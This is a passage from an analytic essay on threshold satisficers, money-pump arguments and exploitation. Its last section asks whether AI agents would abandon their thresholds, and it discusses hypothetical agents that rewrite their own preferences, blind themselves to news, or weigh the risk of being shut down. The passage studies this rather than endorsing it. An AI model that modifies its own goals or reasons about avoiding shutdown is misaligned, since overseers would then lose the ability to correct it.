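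The agent's preference has now reversed, which never happens to a threshold satisficer without a second goal. Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump therefore applies directly. The agent is certain that it would accept the later swap, so refusing the fee is worth only 1 to it, and it will pay any fee below 99. It has no tie to break, so the result doesn't depend on a coin toss and the agent can't escape by resolving ties differently. In plain swaps, the second goal could make the agent lose no more than its surplus, but with a random draw between the offers, the agent can lose nearly everything its gamble is worth.

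### Agents that escape

A maximiser of expected value escapes all of these pumps because it never gives up 10,000 for 100. A threshold satisficer that keeps its current holding in every tie escapes the two-stage pump by refusing both offers. It also has no reason to pay the fee in the forcing version if it knows it will keep the prize.

The capped-utility maximiser may swap 10,000 for 100 after winning, but by its own ranking this leaves it no worse off. It values a 1% chance of either prize at 1, so it would refuse to give up its 150 for such a gamble. If it already held the gamble, it would also refuse the fee, because paying 1 would reduce the capped value from 1 to 0.01 and the later swap would leave that value unchanged. Because this agent satisfies Independence, it ranks the two prizes the same way before and after the draw.

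The two-class satisficer may go along with the two-stage pump, since the gamble and the 100 both pass. In the forcing version, it is indifferent to the fee of 1, because paying leaves an expected value of 99 and refusing leaves 50.50, and both fail. But it can be better off paying if that leaves it with 100 or more. If it holds the 1% chance of 15,000 and expects to toss a coin later, refusing is worth 75.50, which fails, so it strictly prefers to pay any fee up to 50. The trader can force it to give up its surplus in this way, but no more.

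The choice-rule satisficer may also accept both swaps in the two-stage pump, although each swap leaves it with something it likes less. In the forcing version, it pays if its rule is to take the best available option when none reaches the threshold.

### Keeping to a plan

The agent could also commit at the start to keeping the prize. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, defends commitment using a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and always chooses based only on what is still possible. An agent that violates Independence has to give up at least one of these. The post argues for giving up the second, so that the agent chooses the best plan for the whole series and then carries it out without reconsidering. If the threshold satisficer plans to keep the 10,000 and does so, its gamble really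 is worth 100 and it gains nothing by paying the trader's fee.

The post also claims that an agent can avoid money pumps without commitment, by predicting its later choices and planning around them. The forcing version is a counterexample in which the agent pays because it correctly predicts its later choice.

Gustafsson's main objection to commitment is that it would be irrational to follow a plan when, all things considered, one prefers to abandon it. This objection does not apply to the threshold satisficer, because once it has won, it has no preference between 10,000 and 100. It can adopt what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Conservative Approach, following a plan as long as one does not prefer to deviate from it. Gustafsson replies that it is hard to see what would be irrational about deviating, since the reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply. The agent planned to keep the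 prize because this made its gamble worth 100 instead of 1, and that reason no longer applies after the draw.

That is a good objection to the claim that rationality requires the agent to keep to its plan, but the agent may only need to know that it will. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Gustafsson cites for the approach, stresses that it is rational to expect oneself to follow it. If the threshold satisficer can expect this of itself, the probability a is zero and it refuses to pay any fee. This doesn't help an agent that settles ties by effort, because it strictly prefers the 100 after winning and could keep to its plan only by acting against that preference.

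## Whether taking the surplus is exploitation

When a threshold satisficer swaps a guaranteed 150 for 100, it loses 50 and the trader gains 50. Most people would probably call this exploitation, but the agent has no complaint because it ranks the two sums equally.

Money-pump arguments rest on a fairly precise idea of what it takes to be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls it the Principle of Unexploitability. An agent violates the principle if all of the following are true:

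1. The agent follows a plan that gives it a souring of some lottery, that is, a version certainly worse in a respect the agent cares about.
2. The agent prefers the original lottery to the souring.
3. It could have had the original by walking away from all the trader's offers.
4. It knew in advance what offers it would face.

The swap from 150 to 100 meets the third and fourth conditions but not the second, because the agent is indifferent between the two amounts. The swap therefore does not violate the principle and cannot be used in a money-pump argument against the agent. Gustafsson states the same condition elsewhere in the book, where he writes that paying for what one could keep for free is irrational given that one prefers having more money.

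### Whether the agent cares about the 50

Gustafsson also states the principle more loosely, saying that it is irrational to knowingly pay, in some currency one cares about, for what one could have kept for free. This version mentions caring but not preferring. The threshold satisficer cares about money, since it prefers 90 to 80, so the swap seems clearly to violate this version.

That depends on what it means to care about a currency. We might say that an agent cares about money if it sometimes prefers more money to less. The book gives some support to this reading, because it lists the Souring Principle, under which an agent must prefer any option to a souring of it, as a separate requirement of rationality. If an agent counted as caring about money only at amounts where it preferred more, the principle would be true almost by definition, and there would be little point in listing it.

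But this reading counts too much as exploitation. Suppose someone has a thousand logs of firewood and will never burn more than two hundred. They care about firewood, because they would rather have ten logs on a cold night than nine. If a neighbour takes ten of the thousand with their permission, it would be odd to say the neighbour has exploited them.

Alternatively, we could say that an agent cares about money only at amounts where it would rather have more. The threshold satisficer then cares about money only up to 100. On this reading, 100 is not a souring of 150, so the swap fails the first condition as well as the second.

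This reading has a problem too. The threshold satisficer prefers an even chance of 150 or 0, with an expected value of 75, to an even chance of 100 or 0, with an expected value of 50. The gambles differ only in the size of the prize, so the extra 50 matters to the agent here. The owner of the firewood, by contrast, has no reason to prefer an even chance of a thousand logs to an even chance of nine hundred.

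It seems better, then, to say that an agent cares about a difference if the difference ever affects how it ranks lotteries. By this test, the threshold satisficer cares about the 50 it gives up, but the capped-utility maximiser does not, because it counts both prizes as 100 in every lottery.

| | Threshold satisficer | Two-class satisficer | Capped-utility maximiser | Choice-rule satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
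| Prefers 150 to 100 | no | no | no | yes |
| Sometimes prefers more money to less | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranks some gamble lower if a prize of 150 becomes 100 | yes | yes | no | yes |

Gustafsson argues that we should treat two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent between them. A maximiser can rationally prefer 150 to 100, so by this rule they are different outcomes. A defender of the agent therefore can't describe both as "having enough" and conclude that the swap changes nothing.

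Suppose we drop the condition about preference and adopt the stricter principle that an agent must never give up something it cares about, in this sense, and get nothing in return. The swap violates this principle, but the fault would lie in the agent's tie-breaking rule, not in its preferences. A money-pump argument counts against preferences only if they force an agent into a violation, and the threshold satisficer could have refused the swap without ending up worse off by its own ranking.

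An agent that breaks ties by effort can't refuse so easily, since it strictly prefers the trader's 100 if that takes a minute less to collect. But then the 100 is not a souring of the 150, because the saved minute is an advantage the 150 lacks. The agent gives up 50 to get that minute, which most people would consider a terrible trade.

### The case that nobody loses

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off. The swap is a Pareto improvement if it affects only the trader and the agent, because the trader prefers to have 50 more and the agent does not mind having 50 less. On this view, a refusal would be the regrettable outcome, because it leaves 50 with someone who has no use for it.

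An agent is satiated if there is nothing it would prefer to what it has. The standard theory of markets usually assumes that nobody is satiated. However good a consumer's purchases are, there is always some slightly different set of purchases that they would like better. One result that needs this assumption is the first welfare theorem. It concerns a competitive market in which everyone buys what they like best at the going prices, and it rules out any further Pareto improvement. The proof supposes that such an improvement exists and derives a contradiction:

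1. Anyone who becomes better off must get goods that they could not afford before, since otherwise they would have bought them. Their new goods therefore cost more than their old ones.
2. Anyone who becomes no worse off must get goods that cost at least as much as their old ones. Otherwise they could have bought the new goods, had money left over, and spent it on something they liked even better.
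3. All the new goods together therefore cost more than all the old ones, which is impossible if the economy has only redistributed what it had.

The second step fails for a threshold satisficer. It likes 100 as much as 150, the 100 costs 50 less, and it can't buy anything it prefers with the difference. A market with such an agent can reach equilibrium while the agent still holds its 150. Everyone then has the best they can afford, but moving 50 to the trader would be a Pareto improvement.

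Revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they buy, makes a similar assumption. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study how much money an arbitrageur can take from a consumer by supplying their purchases. In their example, the consumer buys one unit of good A and two of good B when the prices are 1 and 2, and later buys two of A and one of B when the prices are 2 and 1. Each purchase costs 5. In each period, the arbitrageur sells the consumer the bundle they want for 5 and buys the other period's bundle for 4. The arbitrageur ends up with no goods and a profit of 2, and the consumer has paid 10 for goods they could have bought for 8.

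Lanier and colleagues prove that the most an arbitrageur can take in this way equals the least utility the consumer can have wasted. The minimum is over all utility functions that are continuous, concave and strictly increasing in the goods, and that fall by 1 for every 1 the consumer spends. Under all of these functions, the consumer always has a use for more goods and more money.

Under those assumptions, the arbitrageur can't gain anything unless the consumer loses at least as much by the consumer's own standards. The threshold satisficer doesn't meet those assumptions, so the trader can gain 50 while the agent loses nothing by its own ranking.

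### A monopolist and an ordinary buyer

An ordinary person can also pay 50 and end up no better or worse off. Suppose a buyer has 150 and would pay at most 50 for a painting. The only seller knows this, has no other use for the painting, and charges exactly 50. If the buyer accepts, they have the painting and 100, and they like that combination just as much as the original 150. The seller has taken the whole gain from the trade. Some people would call this exploitation, but nobody would conclude that something was wrong with the buyer's preferences.

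The threshold satisficer's deal looks worse than the buyer's, because the buyer got a painting for their money and the satisficer got nothing. But the buyer has a complaint that the satisficer lacks. If exploitation means taking an unfair share of the gain from a deal, the buyer can point to a fairer price of 25, which would have split the gain equally. The trader could not have shared any gain with the satisficer, because it would have been exactly as satisfied with 125 or 1,000 in return for its 150.

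One could reply that we should measure a fair share in money rather than satisfaction, because someone who has learned to be content with low wages may still be underpaid. This is a serious objection for people, whose contentment may come from having had few choices and who may have interests that their preferences do not reflect. It is less clear that it applies to an agent that has no interests beyond its preferences and whose threshold did not result from hardship.

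### The rock that nobody can exploit

The defence from indifference covers larger losses the less an agent wants. If we lower the threshold from 100 to 50, the trader can take 100 from an agent that holds 150. If we lower it to 0, the trader can take everything. The agent passes the test each time because it is indifferent to the loss. An agent that wanted nothing would pass whatever it held and whatever trades it made, and would probably end up with nothing.

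The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* argues that agents with preferential gaps can avoid all money pumps that target those gaps by never choosing an option they like less than one they turned down earlier. A critic replied in the comments that one could say something similar about a rock, which nobody can get to act against its preferences because it has none. The critic asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, does not maximise expected utility and still does not lose out. Without one, the critic suspected, the argument amounted to pointing at things somewhere between an agent and a rock and refusing to count their losses as losses.

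The author replied that the rock was the wrong comparison because it can be described as indifferent among all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas the agents in the post have incomplete preferences. Another participant thought the rock proved little either way, since it is a perfect maximiser if we assign it a constant utility function but not a maximiser if we assign it no preferences.

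The author's reply is a good one for agents with gaps. Such an agent still prefers an option to a souring of it, so if it ends up with the souring when it could have kept the original, it has lost something by its own ranking. The claim that it can avoid this is therefore substantive. But the reply does not help the threshold satisficer. Above 100, this agent is indifferent between every sum and a slightly smaller one, which is how the author described the rock. The critic's phrase about things between an agent and a rock therefore fits this agent better than it fits the agents in the post.

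Economists avoid the same problem by assuming that utility is strictly increasing. Under one standard that Lanier and colleagues discuss, a series of purchases is rational if it gives the consumer at least as much total utility as anything else they could have bought with the same money. If the theory allowed constant utility functions, any series of purchases would meet this standard, and no consumer could be called irrational.

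Unlike a rock, however, the threshold satisficer has preferences, and it can lose by its own ranking. It refuses to trade 100 for 99, and when it has 80 it tries to get more. The two-stage pump, which has a draw between its two offers, can leave it with a 1% chance of 100 when it could have kept 150. The agent's indifference therefore excuses some of its losses, including the plain swap, but not others.

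The critic who brought up the rock also held that an agent loses out if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes anything from it. By that standard, a threshold satisficer that always keeps its 150 still loses out, because it turns down 151. Gustafsson has a reason to reject the standard that doesn't depend on satisficing. He imagines a trader who offers someone more and more money in an endless series of trades. The person can stop after any trade and keep the money, but if they accept every trade, they have to give it all back and pay a penalty. Wherever they stop, they pass up a sure gain. Since there seems to be nothing wrong with wanting more money, passing up a sure gain can't by itself show that someone is irrational.

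He thinks giving an exploiter something for nothing is a separate worry. The person in the endless series gives up money they want, but no one else gets it. In the plain swap, the trader does gain, but the agent doesn't mind. The Principle of Unexploitability applies only when an agent gives a trader something for nothing and likes the result less than what it had.

### The satisficer that does lose

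The choice-rule satisficer meets all four conditions of the principle after a single offer, when it swaps 150 for 100. It prefers 150 but counts both sums as permissible, so it knowingly accepts a souring of what it could have kept.

Anyone defending this agent must deny that it should choose what it prefers. Gustafsson's objection to sticking to a plan one would rather abandon applies equally here, because an agent's preferences should already account for everything it cares about. Lanier and colleagues use a measure of wasted utility from the economists Allen and Rehbeck, who interpret it as a measure of satisficing. That interpretation makes sense for a choice-rule satisficer, which has a utility function but does not fully maximise it.

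Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two people who knowingly reject a better option. Mary wants as much of some good as she can get, but has an independent reason to settle for less. The best option might violate someone's rights, for example, or there might be no best option because a genie has offered her any level of well-being she names. Suzy does not want as much as she can get, and takes what is good enough because it gives her what she really wants.

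Only Suzy counts as a satisficer on Tucker's definition. A satisficer aims at a certain level of a good purely for its own sake, not as a way of getting more in the long run, and chooses a lesser option because she knows it reaches that level.

The distinction helps Tucker answer the objection that satisficing is incoherent because it defeats the person's own end. He accepts the objection for someone who ultimately aims to have as much as possible and has no independent reason to take less. But someone who ultimately aims for a life with at least 9 million units of well-being doesn't defeat that aim by choosing 9 million over 9 million and one.

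The threshold satisficer resembles Suzy. It is less clear whether the choice-rule satisficer does. If its preference for 150 expresses its ultimate aim, it defeats that aim when it takes 100. If it merely judges 150 to be better while aiming at 100, its choice is coherent, but calling that judgment a preference in the sense used in money-pump arguments is misleading. Its defender can use either description, but not both.

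### Making things worse down to the threshold

Moral philosophers have discussed satisficing mainly as a rule for actions that affect other people. Under the usual form of consequentialism, people must always bring about the best outcome they can. Many find this too demanding, since it could require them to give away most of their time and money. Under satisficing consequentialism, they need only bring about an outcome that is good enough.

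In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of satisficing consequentialism and argues that all are unacceptable because each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose ten patients will receive medicine by post tomorrow if nobody interferes, and it would be good enough if eight of them did. A simple version of the theory permits a postal worker to throw away two of the parcels, because the outcome is still good enough. Satisficers wanted to excuse people from heroic efforts, but here the best outcome takes no effort, and the worker has to go out of their way to prevent it.

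The swap from 150 to 100 is similar, since the agent could keep its 150 by doing nothing. The threshold satisficer would be just as willing to burn the 50 as to trade it away. Burning it would benefit nobody, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

Some satisficers reply that people may fall short of the best outcome only when achieving it would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this does not work either. One difficulty is that someone who wants the two patients to go without medicine can offer the postal worker 1 to throw the parcels away. The worker would then have to give up 1 to deliver them, so if any sacrifice is enough, the theory again permits throwing them away. The theory could weigh the size of the sacrifice against the harm, but then it would have to take into account how much good is lost above the threshold, which a satisficing theory was meant to avoid.

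Bradley objects that a satisficer has no reason not to do what is best, so doing less is gratuitous. Tucker answers that the goodness of the lesser option is such a reason. A life with 9 million units of well-being is very good, and this is a strong reason to choose it. A reason to choose an option is also a reason to reject the alternatives, including a life with one more unit.

The same 9 million units also give the person a reason to choose the better life, which may seem strange. Tucker points out that a single gain can support either option in ordinary ties too. Suppose someone cares only about total well-being and can give 50 units to either Joe or Jack. The gain of 50 justifies choosing Joe over Jack, and equally justifies choosing Jack over Joe.

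But a tie has no better option, and here there is one. To explain why the person need not take it, Tucker distinguishes between two things that a reason can do. It can justify a choice, which makes the choice acceptable unless something speaks against it. It can also require a choice, which makes it wrong to choose otherwise unless something speaks in favour of doing so. Critics of satisficing assume that a reason to choose the better option always requires it. He proposes a principle called Asymmetry instead:

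- If the lesser option is not good enough, the fact that another is better both justifies and requires choosing the better one.
- If the lesser option is good enough, the fact that another is better only justifies choosing it.

With a threshold of 100, an agent that follows Asymmetry must refuse to trade 100 for 99 but may trade 150 for 100. Tucker thinks that critics who simply assume otherwise beg the question. But he does not claim to have shown that Asymmetry is true, and he calls the result a kind of stalemate, with no good argument on either side.

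His reply seems more convincing for a person's own life than for the postal worker. In his paper, an option is good enough if the person choosing it is well off, and the life with 9 million units meets this standard. But treating eight patients is hardly a reason to throw away the other two parcels. Those eight would get their medicine anyway, and the two who go without are certainly not indifferent.

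Even for the plain swap, the reply doesn't fully explain why the agent would trade. An agent that holds 150 has already reached the level it aims at. Asymmetry would make it acceptable for the agent to take 100 instead, but the agent's aim gives it no reason to do so, so whether it swaps still depends on its tie-breaking rule.

### When someone else values the surplus

The threshold satisficer may also be managing money that belongs to someone else. Suppose an owner gives it 150 for a project and sets its threshold at 100 because that is what the project needs. She expects to get back whatever is left over. If the agent swaps the 150 for 100, it is as satisfied as before, but the owner loses 50 to the trader, so the swap is no longer a Pareto improvement.

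Whether she loses anything by her own standards depends on why she chose the threshold. If she has no use for more than 100, she is as indifferent as the agent. But people who call an amount enough often mean only that nobody needs to make a great effort to get more. If Simon's house seller told an estate agent that he would accept $15,000, he would mean that the estate agent need not spend a year looking for a better offer. He would be angry if offers of $15,000 and $25,000 arrived on the same day and the estate agent took the lower one, even though it met his threshold.

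We can also apply the Principle of Unexploitability to the owner. The agent traded as she had specified, but she prefers 150 to 100 and could have kept the 150 by forbidding it to trade. If she knew that a trader would offer 100 and that the agent accepts ties, she knowingly chose an arrangement that would lose her 50 for nothing, which violates the principle. If she did not know, the trader profited from knowing more than she did, and Gustafsson does not regard such a loss as a sign of irrationality.

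The most the owner can lose through plain swaps is 150 − t, so she could protect herself by raising the threshold. At 140, only 10 would be at risk. But a higher threshold makes it more likely that the agent will hold less than the threshold, where it wants every additional unit, just as a maximiser does. If she set a threshold to prevent that behaviour, raising it defeats her purpose. She would give up less by telling the agent to keep what it has whenever it is indifferent. This does not help when the agent has to choose between two new offers that both meet the threshold. She could tell it to take the larger amount in that case only, and it would still differ from a maximiser because it would refuse to swap its 150 for 151.

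The owner is worse off if the agent breaks ties by effort, because it will then give up 50 of her money to save itself one minute of paperwork. A trader can easily arrange for his offer to take less effort. A purchasing officer behaves similarly if he accepts the more expensive of two adequate bids because that supplier fills in the forms, and an employer would regard this as a breach of duty. Dima and colleagues' fruit buyer, which is satisfied to pay 10 euros for fruit it could have had for 4, is also spending the money of whoever sent it shopping.

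Who owns the money also affects how we should judge the trader. If the agent owns it, the trader takes nothing that anyone minds losing. But if the trader knows that the money belongs to someone else, he is taking 50 from a person who would have refused, through an agent that has no reason to refuse on her behalf. The agent's acceptance is not her consent, because she only told it that 100 was enough for the project.

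## Whether exposure to such trades would make an AI agent abandon its threshold

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to argue that capable AI agents will come to maximise expected utility. They reason that a capable agent will avoid preferences that let others take its resources for nothing, and that only agents that maximise expected utility are free of such preferences. If this coherence argument is right, a designer who gives an agent a threshold to keep its aims modest can't expect the threshold to last.

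### From money pumps to a prediction

The forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the usual statement of the premise about losses, which is that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. This means that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The post adds that people shouldn't expect to notice such failures in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice them too.

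In another version, Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI safety* that competition may over time favour agents that behave like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way, because agents with cyclic preferences lose money. The agent need not notice anything for this to happen.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers the argument as a possible reason to model AI agents as expected utility maximisers. He uses that model but is sceptical of the argument, and cites critical appraisals by Thornley and Bales.

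One objection is that people often call the premise about losses a theorem, but none of the theorems they cite contains it. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Levine states in full. It derives a utility function from the four axioms that Gustafsson's book defends, and losses appear nowhere in it.

Other theorems do mention losses but concern beliefs. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) deals with a predictor whose current valuation of a payoff differs from the valuation it expects to have after updating. A trader can sell such a predictor a series of contracts that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. If D is the distance between the two predictive distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest fraction of the predictor's wealth that a trader can be sure of taking is

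D/(1 + D).

With D = 0.25, this is 20%. A threshold satisficer may have perfectly consistent beliefs. D is then 0, and a trader has to exploit its preferences instead.

The complete class theorem comes closer. Roughly, it states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem takes as given how good each result is. A policy of swapping 150 for 100 is dominated if we measure results in money, but not if we first cap the money at 100. The dispute is over which measure to use, and the theorem does not settle it.

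Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that they only need to assume Completeness and Transitivity as well. This would be a large concession in a debate about agents with preferential gaps, but it makes no difference to the threshold satisficer, which satisfies both axioms and violates only Independence. A second objection applies to every agent. Even if money pumps show that certain preferences are irrational, it doesn't follow that AI agents will lack them, because something would have to cause the agents to lose those preferences.

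### Does the agent have a reason to change?

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen: the agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or a selection process may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

For the first of these, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions. The agent must be able to detect the problem, face a realistic chance of loss large enough to bother about, be motivated by the possibility of loss to become coherent, and be able to alter its preferences. A very capable agent may well meet the first and last conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on the trade.

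After a plain swap, the threshold satisficer has 100 when it could have had 150. It scores both outcomes at 100, so it has no reason to wish it had been a different kind of agent. It would be indifferent between becoming a maximiser to prevent the next such swap and staying as it is.

An agent that gives up 150 for a 1% chance of 10,000 will probably end up with nothing, which it likes much less, so the risky swap may seem different. But changing its preferences after the draw won't bring the 150 back, and if it considers a similar gamble in advance, the two options tie again. A maximiser that loses a fair bet is in the same position, and it doesn't learn from the loss that its preferences were at fault.

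Only the two-stage pump leaves the agent worse off by its own ranking, and so gives it something to correct. But an agent with foresight can refuse the gamble instead. The agent has a stronger reason to change in the forcing version. There it already holds a 1% chance of 10,000 and expects that, if it wins, it will toss a coin to decide whether to trade the prize for 100. Its prospects are then worth 50.50, but they would be worth 100 if it were sure to keep the prize, so it would give up almost 49.50 for a change that guaranteed this.

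Becoming a maximiser would guarantee that the agent could not be traded down to its threshold, but so would a rule to keep what it has whenever options tie. The agent would rank these changes equally, so it has a reason to change how it breaks ties, but no particular reason to give up its threshold.

Becoming a capped-utility maximiser would not help. That agent is also indifferent between 10,000 and 100 after winning, and if it tosses the same coin to choose between them, the arrangement is still worth only 50.50 to the threshold satisficer deciding what to become. The threshold satisficer minds this before the draw, although the capped-utility maximiser would not.

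### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser with the same utility function. The maximiser would do at least as well on average, because it always makes the best decision and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The satisficer also wouldn't have to carry out a complicated plan itself. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found a very reliable way to rule this out.

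The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to an agent that already holds 150, since the result would score 100. But staying a satisficer also scores 100, as does becoming an agent that locks the money away and collects stamps. The agent might favour rewriting itself because that is easier than carrying out the plan, but only if it breaks ties by effort and still has work to do. If it can keep its 150 by doing nothing, rewriting itself is harder.

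One reader asked whether a satisficer with high enough prospects would be content to remain one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would meet its requirement, but staying a satisficer might not. He added that if staying a satisficer always met the requirement, the agent would be content to stay as it is and would never get anything done. This seems to concede the reader's point for an agent already above its threshold. Another reader noted that an agent below its threshold could make the same decisions as a maximiser without rewriting anything.

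A third reader, BruceyB, found a case in which the satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, because 9 is enough. Her prospects are therefore

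½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10, and her prospects would be exactly 9. She strictly prefers to become a maximiser before the toss.

The case resembles the forcing pump, although nobody is trying to exploit Sally. In both, the agent needs a large result in one event to make up for a poor result in another, and expects to stop caring how large that result is once it has it. Sally would have no reason to change if there were some slack. Suppose the second prize is 11 and she would toss a coin to choose between the prizes. She would expect 10 after a win and 9 overall, so she could stay as she is.

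Another objection in the comments was that the example mixes up two kinds of satisficer, which is partly right. If Sally maximised capped utility, she would count 10 paperclips as 9, her expected utility would be 8.5 either way, and she would have no reason to change. But if her target applies to the expected number of paperclips, the example works, because she can predict her own later choice.

A reader replied to BruceyB that choosing the best strategy for the whole show would have much the same effect as rewriting oneself. Armstrong concluded from the example that a satisficer that plans this way would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. According to a further comment, it would still differ from a maximiser because it can use its original tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies reach the threshold. That seems right, since only one strategy reaches 9 in Sally's show,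 but an agent with a sure 150 has many strategies that reach 100.

A designer might instead require the agent to keep its expected utility at or above the threshold from then on. Armstrong tried to design an agent that keeps satisficing but couldn't get it to work. Once such an agent reaches the threshold, it will blind itself or turn itself off so that no bad news can lower its expected utility. For example, an agent that holds a 1% chance of 10,000 would refuse to find out whether it had won.

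In some circumstances, the satisficer would also strictly prefer not to become a maximiser. Armstrong allows for other agents that penalise maximisers. Suppose an agent has a sure 150, but becoming a maximiser would carry a 40% chance of being shut down and losing everything, and it would otherwise keep the 150. Its expected payoff would fall to 90, so it would stay a satisficer.

### What a coherent version would look like

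If the agent, or someone acting on its behalf, removes all its violations of Independence, the result depends on which of its current preferences it keeps.

If the agent abandons its threshold but keeps every strict preference, it becomes an ordinary maximiser. The threshold satisficer ranks all lotteries with an expected value below 100 by that value, however large their prizes. For instance, it prefers a 1% chance of 5,000 to a sure 49, and a sure 51 to that chance. An expected utility maximiser can share all these preferences only if its utility rises in a straight line with money, far beyond the threshold.

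If the agent instead keeps every indifference, it ends up indifferent to everything. It must give 300 and 100 the same utility, and it must also value an even chance of 300 or 0 the same as 100. Both are possible only if 0 has that utility too. The same reasoning applies to a debt of any size, with a large enough prize to balance it. Because this agent has no preferences, it can't be exploited, but it is also practically useless.

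The agent could also keep its ranking of sure sums and change how it ranks gambles, for example by becoming a capped-utility maximiser. It would then refuse the risky swap and the first step of the two-stage pump, and it would still want only 100. But the change would reverse some of its strict preferences. For example, it would now prefer a sure 60 to an even chance of 300 or 0.

| Coherent version | What it keeps | 150 for 100 | 150 for a 1% chance of 10,000 |
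|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of expected value | every strict preference | refuses | refuses |
| Capped-utility maximiser | the ranking of sure sums | either | refuses |
| Agent indifferent to everything | every indifference | either | either |

Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their earlier selves but with less internal conflict. She thinks a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. That seems plausible, but it doesn't determine what the threshold satisficer becomes, because the maximiser has the most similar strict preferences while the capped-utility maximiser comes closest to its idea of having enough.

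If the agent makes the choice itself, it will sometimes favour the maximiser. Suppose it has 80 and expects to be offered an even chance of 300 or 0 in exchange. A maximiser would accept, which scores 100 by the agent's present ranking. A capped-utility maximiser would refuse and stay at 80. A designer who wants the capped version should therefore build it from the start rather than wait for the agent to change itself.

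It is also unclear why an incoherent agent should want to become coherent. AI Impacts mentions that the agent might infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good. Suppose an agent regards a concert ticket as worth exactly 10 and also exactly 12. It can pay 12 for the ticket and then sell it for 10, and it is indifferent to each step. It could conclude that one of the two prices is wrong, or that 10 is as good as 12. By repeating the swaps it can move between any two sums, so the second conclusion makes all sums equally good. Everything it values in money then becomes equally good too, and it can no longer use its preferences to decide how to reform.

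The threshold satisficer's incoherence does not spread like this in plain swaps, because its ranking is transitive and no chain of ties leads from 150 to 99. A chain that includes a draw can lead below the threshold. The agent ranks 150 equal to a 1% chance of 10,000, and 10,000 equal to 100. If it concluded that it may replace the prize with 100 before the draw, 150 would be no better than a 1% chance of 100. It does not reach that conclusion, because it strictly prefers the 150. This preference gives it a reason to fix the problem, a reason that the agent with the two ticket prices does not have.

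### Who would run the pump?

An incoherent agent loses money only if someone knows about its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means. A highly capable AI system may rarely meet such a person. Removing the incoherence also takes effort that could go into other skills, and would not protect the system against threats or traders with better information. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences when three members each rank three plans differently.

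This objection is strong when applied to the two-stage pump, because the trader has to promise a prize of 10,000, persuade the agent that he can pay, and then get it to give up the prize. The objection is weak when applied to plain swaps, which require only someone who asks for too much. A supplier who raises his price until the agent refuses will find the threshold without knowing anything about money pumps. But plain swaps, the trades the agent is most likely to meet, give it no reason to change its preferences.

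The agent can still run into trouble without an adversary, as Sally does. Suppose its prospects depend on a project with a 1% chance of earning 10,000. If it expects to waste most of the money after succeeding, its prospects are already below 100. It then has a reason to make sure it won't waste the money, even if nobody offers it a trade.

### Pressure from owners, training and competitors

The agent's owner may mind losing 50 even if the agent does not. She can change its preferences or replace it with an agent that bargains harder. AI Impacts notes that when the pressure comes from outside, it is less clear that coherence adds anything to the outsider's wish for an agent that shares her preferences. In the plain swap, for example, a capped-utility maximiser is coherent but may also hand over the 50, so an owner who wants the money would be just as dissatisfied with it.

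Training can push an agent to abandon its threshold or to keep it, depending on what the developer rewards. Suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent to increase its average reward over many attempts. If the reward is the money the agent has at the end, each swap of 150 for 100 lowers the reward by 50, so training pushes the agent towards maximising. If the developer caps the reward at 100 on each attempt, the plain swap doesn't lower the reward. But taking the 1% chance of 10,000 lowers the average reward from 100 to 1, so training discourages that swap. The capped reward therefore favours a capped-utility maximiser. To favour a threshold satisficer, the developer would have to average the money over many attempts and then cap the average.

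Levine warns that an agent often fails to adopt the goal its reward expresses, especially when conditions after training differ from those during training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as strengthening whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded actions. The resulting motivations can be as narrow as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one, and they need not add up to a coherent long-term goal. An agent that never met a trader in training may therefore handle ties in ways that nobody selected.

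Competition favours agents that keep their surplus if wealth brings them more work or influence. If two agents each earn 50 a month and one regularly loses its surplus to a trader, that agent will still have 100 after a year, while the other will have 750. But if an agent needs only 100 to stay in business, both survive. Competition does not always favour maximisers of expected value either. A maximiser with 750 would trade it all for a 1% chance of 80,000, which is worth 800 on average, and would then be bankrupt 99% of the time.

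Grace does not claim to know how strong any of these forces is. She observes that people still have the preferences in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that well-designed computers have quickly learned things that took humans that long. For a threshold satisficer, the strongest pressure probably comes from people who want the surplus for themselves. They would have the same reason to remove the threshold even if money pumps did not exist.
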